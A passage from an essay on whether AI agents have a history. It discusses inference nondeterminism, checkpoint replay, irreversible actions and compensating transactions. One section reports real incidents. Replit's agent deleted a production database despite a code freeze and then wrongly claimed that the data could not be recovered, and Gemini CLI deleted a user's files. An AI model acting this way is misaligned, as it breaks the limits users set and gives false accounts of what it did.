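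Turing suggested that a machine could use random numbers to mislead the judge. If the simulation nudges its starting values at random, its second run will differ from its first, as the pendulum's does. Longo (2003), in *Computer Modelling and Natural Phenomena*, answers that a pseudo-random generator is "just another (one line) program". Anyone who restarts the generator from the same seed will get the same nudges and the same run. In the later paper, Longo adds that the nudged simulation varies for the wrong reason, because somebody gave it different numbers, whereas the pendulum varies because its own motion enlarges differences too small to measure. He accepts that a judge who watches a single run of a very chaotic system may be unable to tell whether it is physical or simulated.

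Longo extends the test to people in a footnote. If someone answers a thousand questions today and again tomorrow, the answers will have "only a continuity of meaning" and not the same wording. Most language-model agents behave this way too. A coding agent asked to free disk space on two mornings will probably find the same large files, use somewhat different commands and describe the result in different words. So the agent seems to pass a test that Longo expected computers to fail, but we need to know where its variation comes from.

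### Random choices that a seed can repeat

Most of the variation is deliberate. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program that runs the model draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws a less probable token. The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, so Longo's answer to Turing applies to them. SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models, has a sampling function that computes each draw from the input and a stored seed. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same input and seed then always give the same sample.

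An operator can also set the temperature to zero, so that the program always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Even then, two runs with the same input often differ, and storing the seed doesn't prevent this. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this variation, called inference nondeterminism, from the randomness that developers add on purpose.

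### How other people's requests change an answer

Inference nondeterminism starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits, in a format called floating point, and when they add a very large number to a small one, some or all of the small one's digits are lost. The result of a sum can therefore depend on its order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an example with three numbers:

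(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰, so it is lost before the subtraction. Rounding errors in a language model are far smaller than this, but the model adds up long lists of numbers for every token.

The order usually varies because of changes in the size of the batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. Many people had assumed that it varies because the chip's processors add their results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that this explanation is mostly wrong. When it multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU (the type of chip that runs most language models), the results were identical down to the last bit.

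A large batch has enough sums to keep the whole chip busy, so each processor can compute its own sums from start to finish. A small batch would leave many processors idle, so the software splits one long sum among several of them and adds up their partial results. For eight numbers, it might compute (a + b + c + d) + (e + f + g + h) instead of adding them one after another. Both methods are correct, but they can round differently. The number of other people using the server can therefore slightly change the probabilities behind one user's answer, even though none of their text is used to produce it.

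The change usually has no visible effect, because the most probable token is far enough ahead of the rest. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" has 0.499, a tiny difference in rounding can put "butter" first. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities across repeated runs of four models. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied considerably, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. The top token is therefore most likely to change where several continuations are about equally probable. If the model writes "butter" instead of "eggs", that word becomes part of the text it continues from, and everything after it may change.

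### Identical requests with different results

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, each 1,000 tokens long. All shared the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that. The most common text appeared only 78 times, so two texts picked at random would be identical less than 8% of the time. When the company repeated the test with software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

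How many tokens match between runs depends on the prompt and the model. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time on a small Llama model, then repeated them while the server was handling other traffic. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched for all 512 tokens. Once a token differed, the texts rarely matched again for long.

Different hardware adds to the variation. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, with the model always choosing the most probable token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarizes the results for BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9%, and output length by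 up to 9,000 tokens. Models that write out their reasoning diverged on practically every problem within about the first 100 tokens. Yuan and colleagues recommend a 32-bit format, which makes rounding errors much smaller, but Fu and colleagues note that it takes twice as much memory.

Agents have more opportunities to diverge than chatbots do, because a changed token can change a command, and the command's output then becomes part of the next prompt. In *AgentReplay*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt two programming tasks 50 times each at temperature zero, one from the Python library Astropy and the other from the Python library SymPy. On the SymPy task, 31 of the 50 runs got stuck repeating tool calls and text without making progress, and the longest run produced 7.67 times as many tokens as the average. None of the Astropy runs got stuck, though the amount of text still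 varied a good deal. The experiment shows that rounding and other small differences can determine whether an agent makes progress, but it covers only two tasks and one model, so it can't establish how common such splits are.

### What it costs to make a model repeat itself

The straightforward remedy is batch-invariant software, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. This rules out some of the shortcuts that make the chip fast. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a single GPU, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. SGLang added its own deterministic mode the same month, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how it builds on this work. Hatta's *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports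 that the extra time fell from about 61.5% to 34.35%.

Gond and colleagues measured SGLang's deterministic mode on several workloads and found that it processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. It was especially wasteful when few requests had to be repeatable, because it applied the slower method to the whole batch. When only one request in a batch of 11 had to be repeatable, output fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second.

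LLM-42 uses a small rollback to make the model's output repeatable. It generates tokens by the usual fast method, then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size, so that numbers are always added in the same order. If a token doesn't match the recomputed one, the system discards it and everything after it, keeps the recomputed token and continues from there. The user sees only tokens that have passed the check. More than half of the requests needed no rollback, and in the batch of 11 the system produced 911 tokens per second, almost the normal rate.

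Other developers have since reduced the overhead further. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches with filler so that they always have the same shape, and *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size only for requests that someone wants to repeat. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, noticed that many fast routines already add numbers in a consistent order. Answers vary because the serving software switches between routines depending on the batch, so *Detent* fixes the few values that control the switching.

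| Method | What the developers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant software (Thinking Machines Lab) | Time for 1,000 answers | 42 s, against 26 s normally |
| SGLang's deterministic mode (Gond and colleagues) | Tokens per second | 24–36% fewer than normal |
| LLM-42 (Gond and colleagues) | Tokens per second, with 1 of 11 requests repeatable | 911, against 931 normally |
| Detent (Xin and colleagues) | Time per token | 1.04–1.17 times normal |

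These figures come from different models, hardware and measures, and in three of the four rows the developers tested their own systems, so the table isn't a ranking. But if Detent's results hold up elsewhere, the time that repeatability adds to a run has fallen in about a year from more than half of the normal running time to an amount most operators would hardly notice.

Making a model independent of the batch doesn't make it fully repeatable. *Vosti* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the same model, setup, prompt and sampling state must always produce exactly the same scores for the possible next tokens. In its tests, the deterministic modes of both SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, produced mismatches when the tests varied the batch size, whether a long prompt was processed in one piece or several, and whether work from an earlier request was reused. *Vosti*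 also presents a system built to meet the standard, with a verified design, and reports that it runs about as fast as ordinary software when most of the work is writing output. A different type of GPU can still give a different answer, a problem that *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* tries to solve.

### How small differences add up over a long run

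An agent's run may have a hundred steps or more, and each is a chance to diverge. Suppose that two runs of the same task have a 99% chance of agreeing at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that they agree at all 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

or about 37%. With 99.9% agreement per step, it is about 90%, and with 95% it is about 0.6%. Even 99% is demanding if every token has to match. If the agent writes 500 tokens per step, two runs can differ at only about one token in 50,000.

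Real steps are not independent, and some are more likely than others to differ between runs. A difference is much more likely when the agent could reasonably run either of two commands than when it only has to confirm that a file exists. Two runs can also differ in wording but issue the same commands, and they may leave behind the same files. Replay therefore succeeds more often for an operator who needs only the same result than for one who needs the same text. But the different wording stays in the agent's context and may change a close choice forty steps later.

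### When the environment has changed

In an earlier example, we wrote a run as F(C, r, e), where C is the checkpoint, r the random draws and e whatever comes in from outside. A stored seed fixes r, and deterministic serving keeps F the same each time, but operators can control e only as far as they control the environment.

Environment drift is any change between runs in the websites, services, clocks or data that an agent uses. A restored agent that asks for the date gets the current date, unless the operator has also set back the clock. If a program was waiting for a reply when the operator took the checkpoint, the other computer may have closed the connection by the time the operator restores it. If the program then resends a payment request, someone may pay twice. A search engine may return a page that didn't exist during the first run, or the same pages in a different order.

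Repeating the same clicks in the same app may not lead to the same screen. Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026) train agents to use phone and computer interfaces. In *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, they warn that replayed actions can diverge from the original run because of slow loading, animations and timing. For example, a click that comes half a second too early may miss a button that is still moving into place. They restore saved checkpoints instead of replaying actions.

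Joshi and colleagues note that companies may also update a model without changing its name. They add that OpenAI offers a seed setting and a code identifying the system's configuration, but promises only "mostly consistent" results. If a company retires the model, an operator can no longer replay the run, even with the seed, the prompts and a full copy of the sandbox. An operator who has downloaded a model's weights avoids this problem as long as suitable hardware is available.

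Researchers who test web agents have to choose between repeatable websites and real ones. *WebArena* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) provides working imitations of several kinds of site, including a shop, a forum and a code-sharing service. Researchers run these sites on their own computers and can reset them, so every agent starts with the same products and messages. *Online-Mind2Web* (2025) sets 300 tasks on 136 live websites. An agent that does well there has coped with real pages, but one tested in March and another tested in June may have faced different layouts, prices and security checks, so part of the difference between their scores may come from the websites. Replicas avoid this problem, but they go out of date and leave out much of what makes the web hard to use, and neither type of test can restore the real web to an earlier state.

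An operator could record every reply from the network and feed the replies back during the next run. This works as long as the agent makes the same requests in the same order, but a small difference in the model's output can change a request. If the agent searches for "free disk space linux" where it previously searched for "clear disk space linux", there is no recorded reply, and the operator has to invent one or contact the live service.

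### Replaying a record without deciding again

Recorded replay avoids divergence altogether. Pan and colleagues use it in AgentReplay to compare ways of running agents on a server. Without replay, one setup can look faster than another merely because the agent finished in fewer steps. AgentReplay records the tokens that the model reads and writes, the order of the requests and how long each tool takes.

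During a replay, the model performs its normal calculation and selects a token, which the software replaces with the recorded one before the model continues. If the model selects "rm" where the record has "ls", the replay continues with "ls". AgentReplay doesn't run the tools again, so a replay never deletes a file or sends a message a second time. Instead, it waits for as long as the tools originally took. For the SymPy task, this reduced the standard deviation of the total time from about 115% of the average to 1.3%.

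The record can come from another model. Small models often fail or get stuck before they reach the later stages of a long task, so AgentReplay can force a small model through a more capable model's run, token by token, even if the small model couldn't solve the task itself. A recorded replay is therefore little evidence that an agent would act the same way again, because the replay would look the same even if the model tended to do something different at every step.

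Exact replay and recorded replay therefore have different consequences for the argument about history. If an operator can restore the noon checkpoint and the agent deletes samples.csv again by going through the same process, it seems doubtful that the first deletion was a unique event. If the operator only forces the model to reproduce the recorded deletion, that gives us no new reason to doubt that the first was unique, just as a wedding video doesn't make the couple's commitment less serious.

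In an intermediate case, an operator stores the random draws and the replies from the network but lets the model compute every token. This is an exact replay with recorded inputs, because the model still determines the output. It differs from a token-by-token replay in what could happen if somebody changed the prompt. The agent might do something else in an exact replay, but in a token-by-token replay it would do the same as before.

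### Bacteria that evolved again from the freezer

A well-known biology experiment shows the difference between resetting and exact replay. In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from almost identical ancestors. His team moves a small part of each population to a fresh flask every day and freezes a sample every 500 generations. The frozen samples work much like checkpoints, because the team can revive one, start several populations from it, and compare them with their ancestors.

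The flasks contain glucose, which the bacteria eat, and citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one of the twelve populations began to use the citrate. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli*, considered two explanations. A single, extremely rare mutation might have been responsible, in which case it could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations in that population might have made the ability easier to evolve.

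To find out, they revived bacteria from different points in the population's past, none of which could yet grow on citrate, and let them evolve again. In three such experiments, the ability evolved again in 4 of 72 populations, 5 of 340 and 8 of 2,800. These successes came from later samples. In separate tests, the team found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples from the first 15,000 generations. They concluded that some change by generation 20,000 had made the ability more likely to evolve.

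The bacteria can be reset from outside and can branch, but nobody can replay their evolution exactly, because the mutations happen at different times and in different cells. The researchers would have learned very little from a single replay, because they were comparing probabilities, which required thousands of populations. Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction for language models. They call a model bitwise deterministic if it produces exactly the same output every time. It has distributional reproducibility if different outcomes keep the same frequencies over many runs. They think developers should usually aim for the second, since a single repeatable answer hides how often the model would otherwise have gone wrong. Longo similarly says that one can repeat the overall behavior of a gas, though not the path of a particular molecule.

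The frozen samples also complicate the enactivist argument. Bacteria are the enactivists' standard example of beings that maintain themselves and have something to lose, and keeping their ancestors frozen doesn't seem to change that. Enactivists can point out that the team restores a population, not an individual's life. Still, these living things can go back to an earlier state and start again, and almost nobody would say that they therefore have no history.

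### Unrepeatable in principle or in practice

The differences between an agent's runs inside a closed sandbox are an engineering problem. As Thinking Machines Lab explains, a server that receives the same requests in the same way will give the same answers. A user sees variation because the batch also depends on other people's requests, which the user doesn't control. An operator could log the size of every batch and restore it, or use a system such as Detent that keeps batch size from affecting the answers. Small numerical differences can grow into different actions by an agent, much as small differences in how a chaotic pendulum starts grow into different motions. But the agent's differences come from values that a computer can store, whereas no measurement of the pendulum records all the digits that affect its later motion.

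An agent that drew its random numbers from a quantum device instead of a seeded generator could still be replayed exactly if an operator had saved the numbers. Longo allows that quantum physics, on a common interpretation, involves events that nothing determines in advance. Nobody could make the device produce the same numbers again, but the agent would receive them as ordinary bits, which the operator could feed back to it. To prevent such a replay, the agent would need a part whose relevant state nobody could copy, as Hinton's mortal computation or Aaronson's proposal about irreversible records might require.

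Some events outside the sandbox can't be repeated, however good the engineering. If an agent asks a user whether it may delete samples.csv, the operator can save the user's reply but can't reset the user, who will remember the question if asked again and may be annoyed. Longo anticipated something like this in 2003, when he wrote that distributed networks interfere with the exactness of computing and that engineers work hard to restore it. An agent that deals with people is part of a process that nobody can rerun. But so is a pocket calculator on an accountant's desk, and it would be odd to say that the calculator gains a history of its own from the accountant.

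On Longo's test, an agent in a closed sandbox with deterministic serving and a stored seed counts as a machine, since it does the same thing when run again. An ordinary commercial agent appears not to count as one, but only because nobody has fixed its inputs. It would be strange if whether an agent is situated depended on its serving software or how busy the server is.

Rounding errors alone don't give an agent a history, because a history has to shape what comes later and randomness alone doesn't do that. A fair coin is unpredictable, but its hundredth toss doesn't depend on the first ninety-nine. In the simulated urn with a fixed seed, early draws shape everything after them, yet the whole sequence repeats exactly. When an agent flips between "eggs" and "butter" because of the load on a server, it is more like the coin at that moment. If it then spends the afternoon working from a recipe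 with butter in it, the choice affects what comes later, just as it would if a seed had fixed it.

Researchers could test agents for this kind of dependence as Blount and his coauthors did with bacteria. They could start fifty runs from the noon checkpoint, when the agent has seen only a list of large files, and fifty from a later checkpoint, after it has opened samples.csv and found the test data. If the agent often deletes the file from the first checkpoint and almost never from the second, then what it did between them changed how likely it is to delete the file. An enactivist could reply that a few added lines of context are much less history than 20,000 generations of mutations, or that real historical change must create new possibilities and not just shift the odds. The bacteria that evolved the ability to live on a new food come closer to that standard. But showing that the agent falls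 short of it would require examining what changes in the agent over time, which is easier when researchers can restore checkpoints.

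## Actions that no rollback reaches

A coding agent in a closed sandbox can damage only what its operator can restore. But companies also use agents to send email, pay invoices and change records on other people's computers, and nobody keeps a checkpoint that covers the customer, the bank and the supplier. Someone who thinks situatedness requires irreversible acts can therefore accept that sandboxes lack them without concluding that all digital environments do.

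Database engineers have known for decades that some actions cannot be rolled back. It is less clear that performing them makes an agent situated.

### Real actions and the output commit problem

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) explains how a database can keep its records consistent when something fails halfway through a job. A transaction is a group of actions that the system either completes or cancels as a whole, and committing it makes it final. Gray took the idea from contract law and compares it to a wedding, in which either person can still refuse until the minister has heard both answers. After the commit, only a further transaction can change the result. For example, an employer who has underpaid somebody makes a second payment and leaves the first in the books. An agent that buys a plane ticket for somebody has made a final purchase, so Aaronson's remark that AI never really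 "commits" to anything is false in this technical sense.

Gray calls an action unprotected if nobody will need to undo it, such as writing to a temporary file. A protected action, such as changing a database record, is one the system can undo because it logs the old value. A real action, such as dispensing cash, is one nobody can undo. Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus unwound on his way into the Labyrinth. Following it back undid his journey in, but not his killing of the Minotaur.

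The most a system can do about a real action is to postpone it. It records the action and performs it only when the transaction commits. A coding agent could likewise put its emails in an outbox for the operator to release after the tests pass. This works only if the agent can continue without a reply. If it can't choose a hotel until it knows whether the airline has accepted a booking, it must send the booking first.

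Engineers met the same limit when they tried to make groups of computers recover from crashes. Suppose one computer sends a message and then returns to a checkpoint saved before it sent it. The other computer now holds a message that, according to the sender's restored state, was never sent. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, explains that the receiver must then roll back too, as must any computer it has sent messages to since. In the worst case, called the domino effect, every computer returns to its starting state. But the survey points out that the outside world can't roll back with them, because a printer can't take back a character and a cash machine can't recover the money from a customer.

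This leads to the output commit problem. Before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must make sure that no later failure will force it back to a state from before the message. *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, an IBM patent by Strom and Yemini (1987), gives an example. One part of a system receives some input and passes a result to another part to be printed. If the first part crashes before it has saved the input to permanent storage, it can't reproduce the result, and the printed page will show a result that the recovered system never computed. The second part therefore doesn't print the page until it receives confirmation that the input has been saved.

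The wait is unnecessary if the receiver can take part in the recovery. The patent describes a database that starts work on a message provisionally and discards the work if the sender withdraws the message. Whether an action can be undone therefore depends on what else can roll back with the system. In training, an agent's payment command may go to a program that imitates a bank, which the operator can restore along with everything else. Once a company connects the agent to a real bank, the same command moves money, and the agent may be unable to tell the bank from the imitation.

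Agents that run on language models fit this theory badly. The recovery methods assume that a restored program will do the same thing again if it gets the same messages in the same order, but a restored model may word its request differently. The methods are also designed for crashes, after which the messages already sent are meant to stand. An operator who rolls an agent back because it made a bad choice wants to return to a point before the message was sent, which output commit is designed to prevent. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) considers a similar problem in databases, where transactions were correct as far as the system could tell but people later found, for outside reasons, that they were mistakes. Standard recovery couldn't undo these transactions, so the paper uses compensation instead.

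### What remains of a cancelled trip

Gray used the example of a travel agent to show where ordinary transactions stop working. The customer thinks of the trip as a single transaction, but the airline, the hotel and the car rental company each see a separate one, and the travel agent can't cancel any of them on its own once it is complete. Garcia-Molina and Salem's saga pattern suits such jobs because every step has a compensating step. They designed it mainly to keep long jobs from holding up short ones in a single database. Engineers now use it across separate companies and services, and *Fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas*, an engineering blog post, also uses a trip as its example.

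Suppose a software agent books a flight for $400 and a hotel for $250, emails the customer to confirm both, and then finds that no rental cars are available. The customer doesn't want the trip without a car, so the agent tries to undo its steps in reverse order.

| Step | Compensating step | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Book flight, $400 | Cancel, with a refund of $340 | A $60 fee and the airline's records |
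| Book hotel, $250 | Cancel, with a full refund | The hotel's records |
| Email a confirmation | Email a correction | Two emails, and whatever the customer did after reading the first |

The customer's account is down $60 (−400 − 250 + 250 + 340 = −60). The customer may also have asked for a week off work after reading the first email. Another traveler may have found the flight full and taken a train, and no compensating step does anything for that person.

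These leftovers are hard to avoid because outsiders can see each step of a saga as soon as it finishes. An ordinary database transaction hides its changes from other transactions until it commits, so nobody relies on something the system may still withdraw. A travel agent can't do this, because a hotel has to know about a reservation to hold the room. Compensation can also fail. Gray suggests that, as a last resort, the compensating transaction could send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

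Disclosing information is especially hard to compensate for. If an agent emails a patient's diagnosis to the wrong address, it can ask the recipient to delete the message, but the recipient may already have read it. A leaked password is easier to deal with because, unlike a diagnosis, it can be changed, which makes the old one useless.

### A restored agent that paid twice

A rollback can also cause an irreversible loss. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) describes an agent that a user asks to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a unique reference number and completes the transfer. It then contacts a receipt service, whose faulty reply makes the agent crash, and the software that runs the agent automatically restores it to a checkpoint from just before the transfer. The agent has no memory of the payment, so it pays again with a new reference number. The bank would have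 rejected a second request with the old number as a duplicate, but it treats this one as a new transfer, so Bob receives $1,000 in total.

In the experiment, all 10 runs with a restore produced a duplicate, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. This is good evidence that the restore caused the duplicates, but weaker evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. The researchers used one model, Qwen3-32B, run through Claude Code, and they simulated the bank and other services. Even if the true rate in their setup were only 74%, ten runs would all produce duplicates about one time in twenty.

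The choice of reference number also matters. Software generates these numbers at random so that no two will match, and an ordinary program that generated a new one after a restore would also pay twice. Zheng and colleagues explain that engineers normally prevent this by saving the random value and reusing it. The bank might have recognized the second request as a repeat if the agent had taken its reference from Bob's invoice or chosen one before the checkpoint. The paper's conclusion that agents inevitably make different requests after a restore is therefore too strong.

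Zheng and colleagues also collected at least 45 reports of similar trouble from 12 agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents. In LangGraph, tools ran again when an agent resumed, and CrewAI sent the same emails twice. Users of n8n reported repeated charges, and Google's documentation for its framework warns that rewinding doesn't undo effects on outside systems. The researchers found no framework that guarantees a tool call will take effect exactly once. But many of the reports are complaints on public forums, so they don't show how common the problem is. Some also have little to do with restoring an agent. Cursor's entry, for example, concerns an undo command that also reverted the work of unrelated agents.

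The paper proposes keeping a log of irreversible tool calls outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If the agent asked to pay Bob $500 again, the system would return the bank's earlier reply without contacting the bank. If it asked to pay somebody else, the system would stop the call, show what had already happened and require an explicit decision to start a new branch. The researchers haven't built this system, and they admit that the second model could misjudge a call. They also warn that somebody with access to a rewind command could exploit such gaps.

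In a fully reset sandbox, an agent can find no trace of its first run. But if the agent moved money through an outside bank during that run, it could open the account statement and find a payment that it has no record of making. The enactivist argument against resettable environments requires that an operator can erase the agent's history, which no operator can do in this case.

### An early proposal for careful agents

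The remedies so far rely on the system around the agent. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) wanted the agent itself to avoid doing harm. In one of their examples, which is nearly the same as ours, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

They proposed two kinds of instruction. Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent gets its orders, and W₁ to Wₙ the states after each of its n actions. For a condition C:

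dont-disturb(C): if C is true in W₀, it stays true in every state from W₁ to Wₙ

restore(C): if C is true in W₀, it is true again in Wₙ, unless the goal requires it to be false

One such condition is that every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape. An agent that must not disturb this condition has to copy paper.tex to tape before deleting it, or find another way to free the space. If it can do neither, it must refuse the order. A restore instruction is weaker. An agent that uncompresses old mail files to search them should compress them again afterwards, but it may leave them uncompressed if it can't carry out the user's order otherwise.

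A restore instruction requires only that the last state match the first, whatever happened in between. This is harmless for compressed files that nobody else was using. If an agent publishes a private address on a website and takes it down an hour later, the website is restored, but people may have copied the address. Real actions therefore need the stricter instruction. Weld and Etzioni expected tidying up to be easy in most software because "Most actions are reversible", and noted that people often design environments to make them so. To keep the problem manageable, they also assumed that the agent knows the complete state of the world, that nobody else changes it, and that every action has predictable effects. None of these assumptions holds for an agent that writes to strangers.

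### Whose loss it is

An enactivist can accept everything the engineers say about real actions and still deny that these actions make the agent situated. When the agent paid Bob twice, the customer lost $500, or the operator did if it reimbursed the customer. The payment was irreversible, but the agent lost nothing, because its process kept running, its weights stayed the same, and its existence didn't depend on the money. On this view, an agent taken out of the sandbox can harm more people, but harming them doesn't make it a being that has to maintain itself.

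The cash machine, like the office printer discussed earlier, supports this reply. It has irreversible effects on other people but is not situated, so such effects are not enough for situatedness.

The enactivist shouldn't claim, though, that a loss to somebody else never counts. A surgeon who operates on the wrong knee doesn't injure her own, yet her situation is very serious, since she may lose her license and feel remorse for the rest of her life. Even if she were about to retire and nobody would ever find out, most people would say that the patient's knee was at stake for her during the operation, because she cared about the patient. The enactivist can agree and say that only a being to which things already matter can come to care about someone else. This position is reasonable, but it rests on the disputed premise that things matter only to beings that maintain themselves, and the double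 payment doesn't support that premise.

A defender of software agents can look instead for cases in which an action's consequences affect the agent itself. Suppose a company gives an agent an account with $1,000 to organize a conference. The agent pays Bob $500 for catering, crashes, and pays him again after being restored. It now has no money to hire a hall. A supplier that has received too many messages might also block the agent's address, or the company might withdraw the agent's permission to make payments. *Always-On Agents* treats permissions, credentials and open commitments as part of an agent's lasting state, along with its memories, because each can affect what the agent does next. The survey contrasts agents that have this lasting state with those that start afresh for every task, whose past doesn't affect what they do.

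These agents have fewer options because of what they did, and restoring a checkpoint doesn't bring those options back. This is relevant to whether they have a history in Di Paolo and colleagues' sense, which requires a change in what is possible. Losing an account or a permission is a modest example of such a change. If the supplier or the bank refuses to restore it, the operator can't reverse the loss alone, even with a complete copy of the sandbox.

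Irreversibility bears less on whether the agent has something at stake. A vending machine that has given out its last coins can't give change to the next customer. Its past actions have reduced what it can do, but nobody thinks it has suffered a loss. Someone who thinks irreversibility does give the agent a stake can reply that the vending machine carries on as before, while the agent may notice the empty account, ask Bob for a refund and look for a cheaper hall. But this reply depends on the agent's pursuit of a goal, and the enactivist never accepted that a goal from a user gives an agent a stake.

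The agent that loses options may also not be the one that acted. In the conference example, the thread that made the first payment ended with the crash. The thread that can't hire a hall is a different continuation from the same checkpoint, and half of the money was gone before it did anything. If the supplier blocks the company's address, the block will hamper every agent that the company later starts with that address, including agents that never wrote to anyone. The losses are attached to the account and the address, so they affect any thread that later uses them.

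The defender could answer that the account, the permissions and the commitments are parts of the agent. *Always-On Agents* comes close to this view when it counts them as part of the system that acts. This larger agent survives the crash, and a restore leaves it with something like partial amnesia. Its operator can't fully reset it, so the argument about erased histories doesn't apply. But the earlier reply, that an episode is lived only once from the inside, works only if the agent is roughly a single thread, which never gets samples.csv back. A defender who uses both replies has to explain why the agent ends with its thread in the case of the lost file but outlives it in the case of the lost money.

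An agent that paid for its own computing would be a harder case for the enactivist. Suppose it earned money from small jobs, and its server company switched it off when its account was empty. A double payment could then end its activity, and an agent that saved money to keep running would be regulating itself to avoid a breakdown, which is roughly what Di Paolo's idea of adaptivity requires. The enactivist could object that the agent's files would still be on a disk, ready to run once somebody paid. But Lenski's frozen bacteria also stay inactive until someone revives them, and enactivists still consider bacteria adaptive.

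A better objection is that the agent would be buying its upkeep without doing any of it. People would still make the chips, repair the servers and supply the electricity. People buy much of their own upkeep too, but they still have to digest the food they buy. The agent's reason for trying to keep running would also matter. If a user had told it to stay solvent so that it could finish more jobs, the money would be a resource for somebody else's goal, like the budget for the conference.

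## How final the consequences have been in real cases

In July 2025, an agent deleted the production (live) database of an app that the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building on Replit, a service that writes and hosts software. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, during which the agent was supposed to change nothing. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent said it had "destroyed months of work" and, when prompted to score itself, rated the damage at 95 out of 100.

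The agent also told Lemkin that the loss was permanent. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin says he was assured that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that every version of the data was gone, but he then found that the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data manually, but in both accounts he got it back.

The Stack pointed out that Replit had already documented that a rollback reverses database changes. According to the same documentation, a rollback also discards all work done after the checkpoint and returns the agent's conversation to that point. This would remove the agent's own record of the deletion, though Lemkin had already posted screenshots of it. SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered Lemkin a refund. The company also separated development databases from those used by live apps.

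Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Either way, a user who believed it might have started rebuilding the database by hand and never tried the rollback, making a recoverable loss permanent. Vanlightly's *Remediation* discusses this case and one from a few days later, in which Google's coding agent Gemini CLI deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out. Someone who runs an agent on a personal computer may have no hosting company that keeps checkpoints, so recovery can depend on whether they made a backup.

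### Who can reverse a payment or a trade

A payment can be hard to reverse even when everyone agrees it was theft. Ethereum is a public ledger with copies on thousands of computers that all apply the same rules, and its users expect recorded payments to stand. In June 2016, someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, and took about $50 million in ether, the ledger's currency. The fund's rules prevented the thief from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, which gave the people running the network time to argue about what to do. In July, most of them switched to software that moved the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim it.

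Unrelated payments made since the theft still counted, so the change wasn't a rollback. Some people rejected it and kept the old rules, which split the ledger into two branches. Their branch continues as Ethereum Classic, and the thief kept the money there but lost it on the other branch.

In February 2025, thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion in ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Some people called for another reversal, but Ethereum developers rejected the idea. The network's operators could in principle have agreed to change the record, as in 2016. But this time no rule stopped the thieves from moving the ether, and they quickly began sending it through other accounts and converting it into other currencies. Many more businesses also relied on the ledger than in 2016, so undoing the theft would have disrupted payments by far more people who had nothing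 to do with it. Bybit replaced the missing ether through loans and purchases, which protected its customers but did not reverse the theft.

Stock exchanges have rules for cancelling erroneous trades. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved at least 30% from the start of the day. Trades in more than a hundred other stocks stood. Knight lost over $400 million and needed a rescue by outside investors within days. Cancelling all the trades would have saved Knight but hurt the traders on the other side, who had done nothing wrong and might already have resold the shares.

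The law can also set the point at which a payment becomes final. Under the European Union's Settlement Finality Directive, each recognized payment system must define a moment after which no participant or outsider can revoke a payment order. The rule protects banks from having to unravel thousands of later payments if another bank goes bankrupt. The payment is then final in the legal sense, even if someone with access to the ledger could easily change the numbers.

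### Tests that reached real systems

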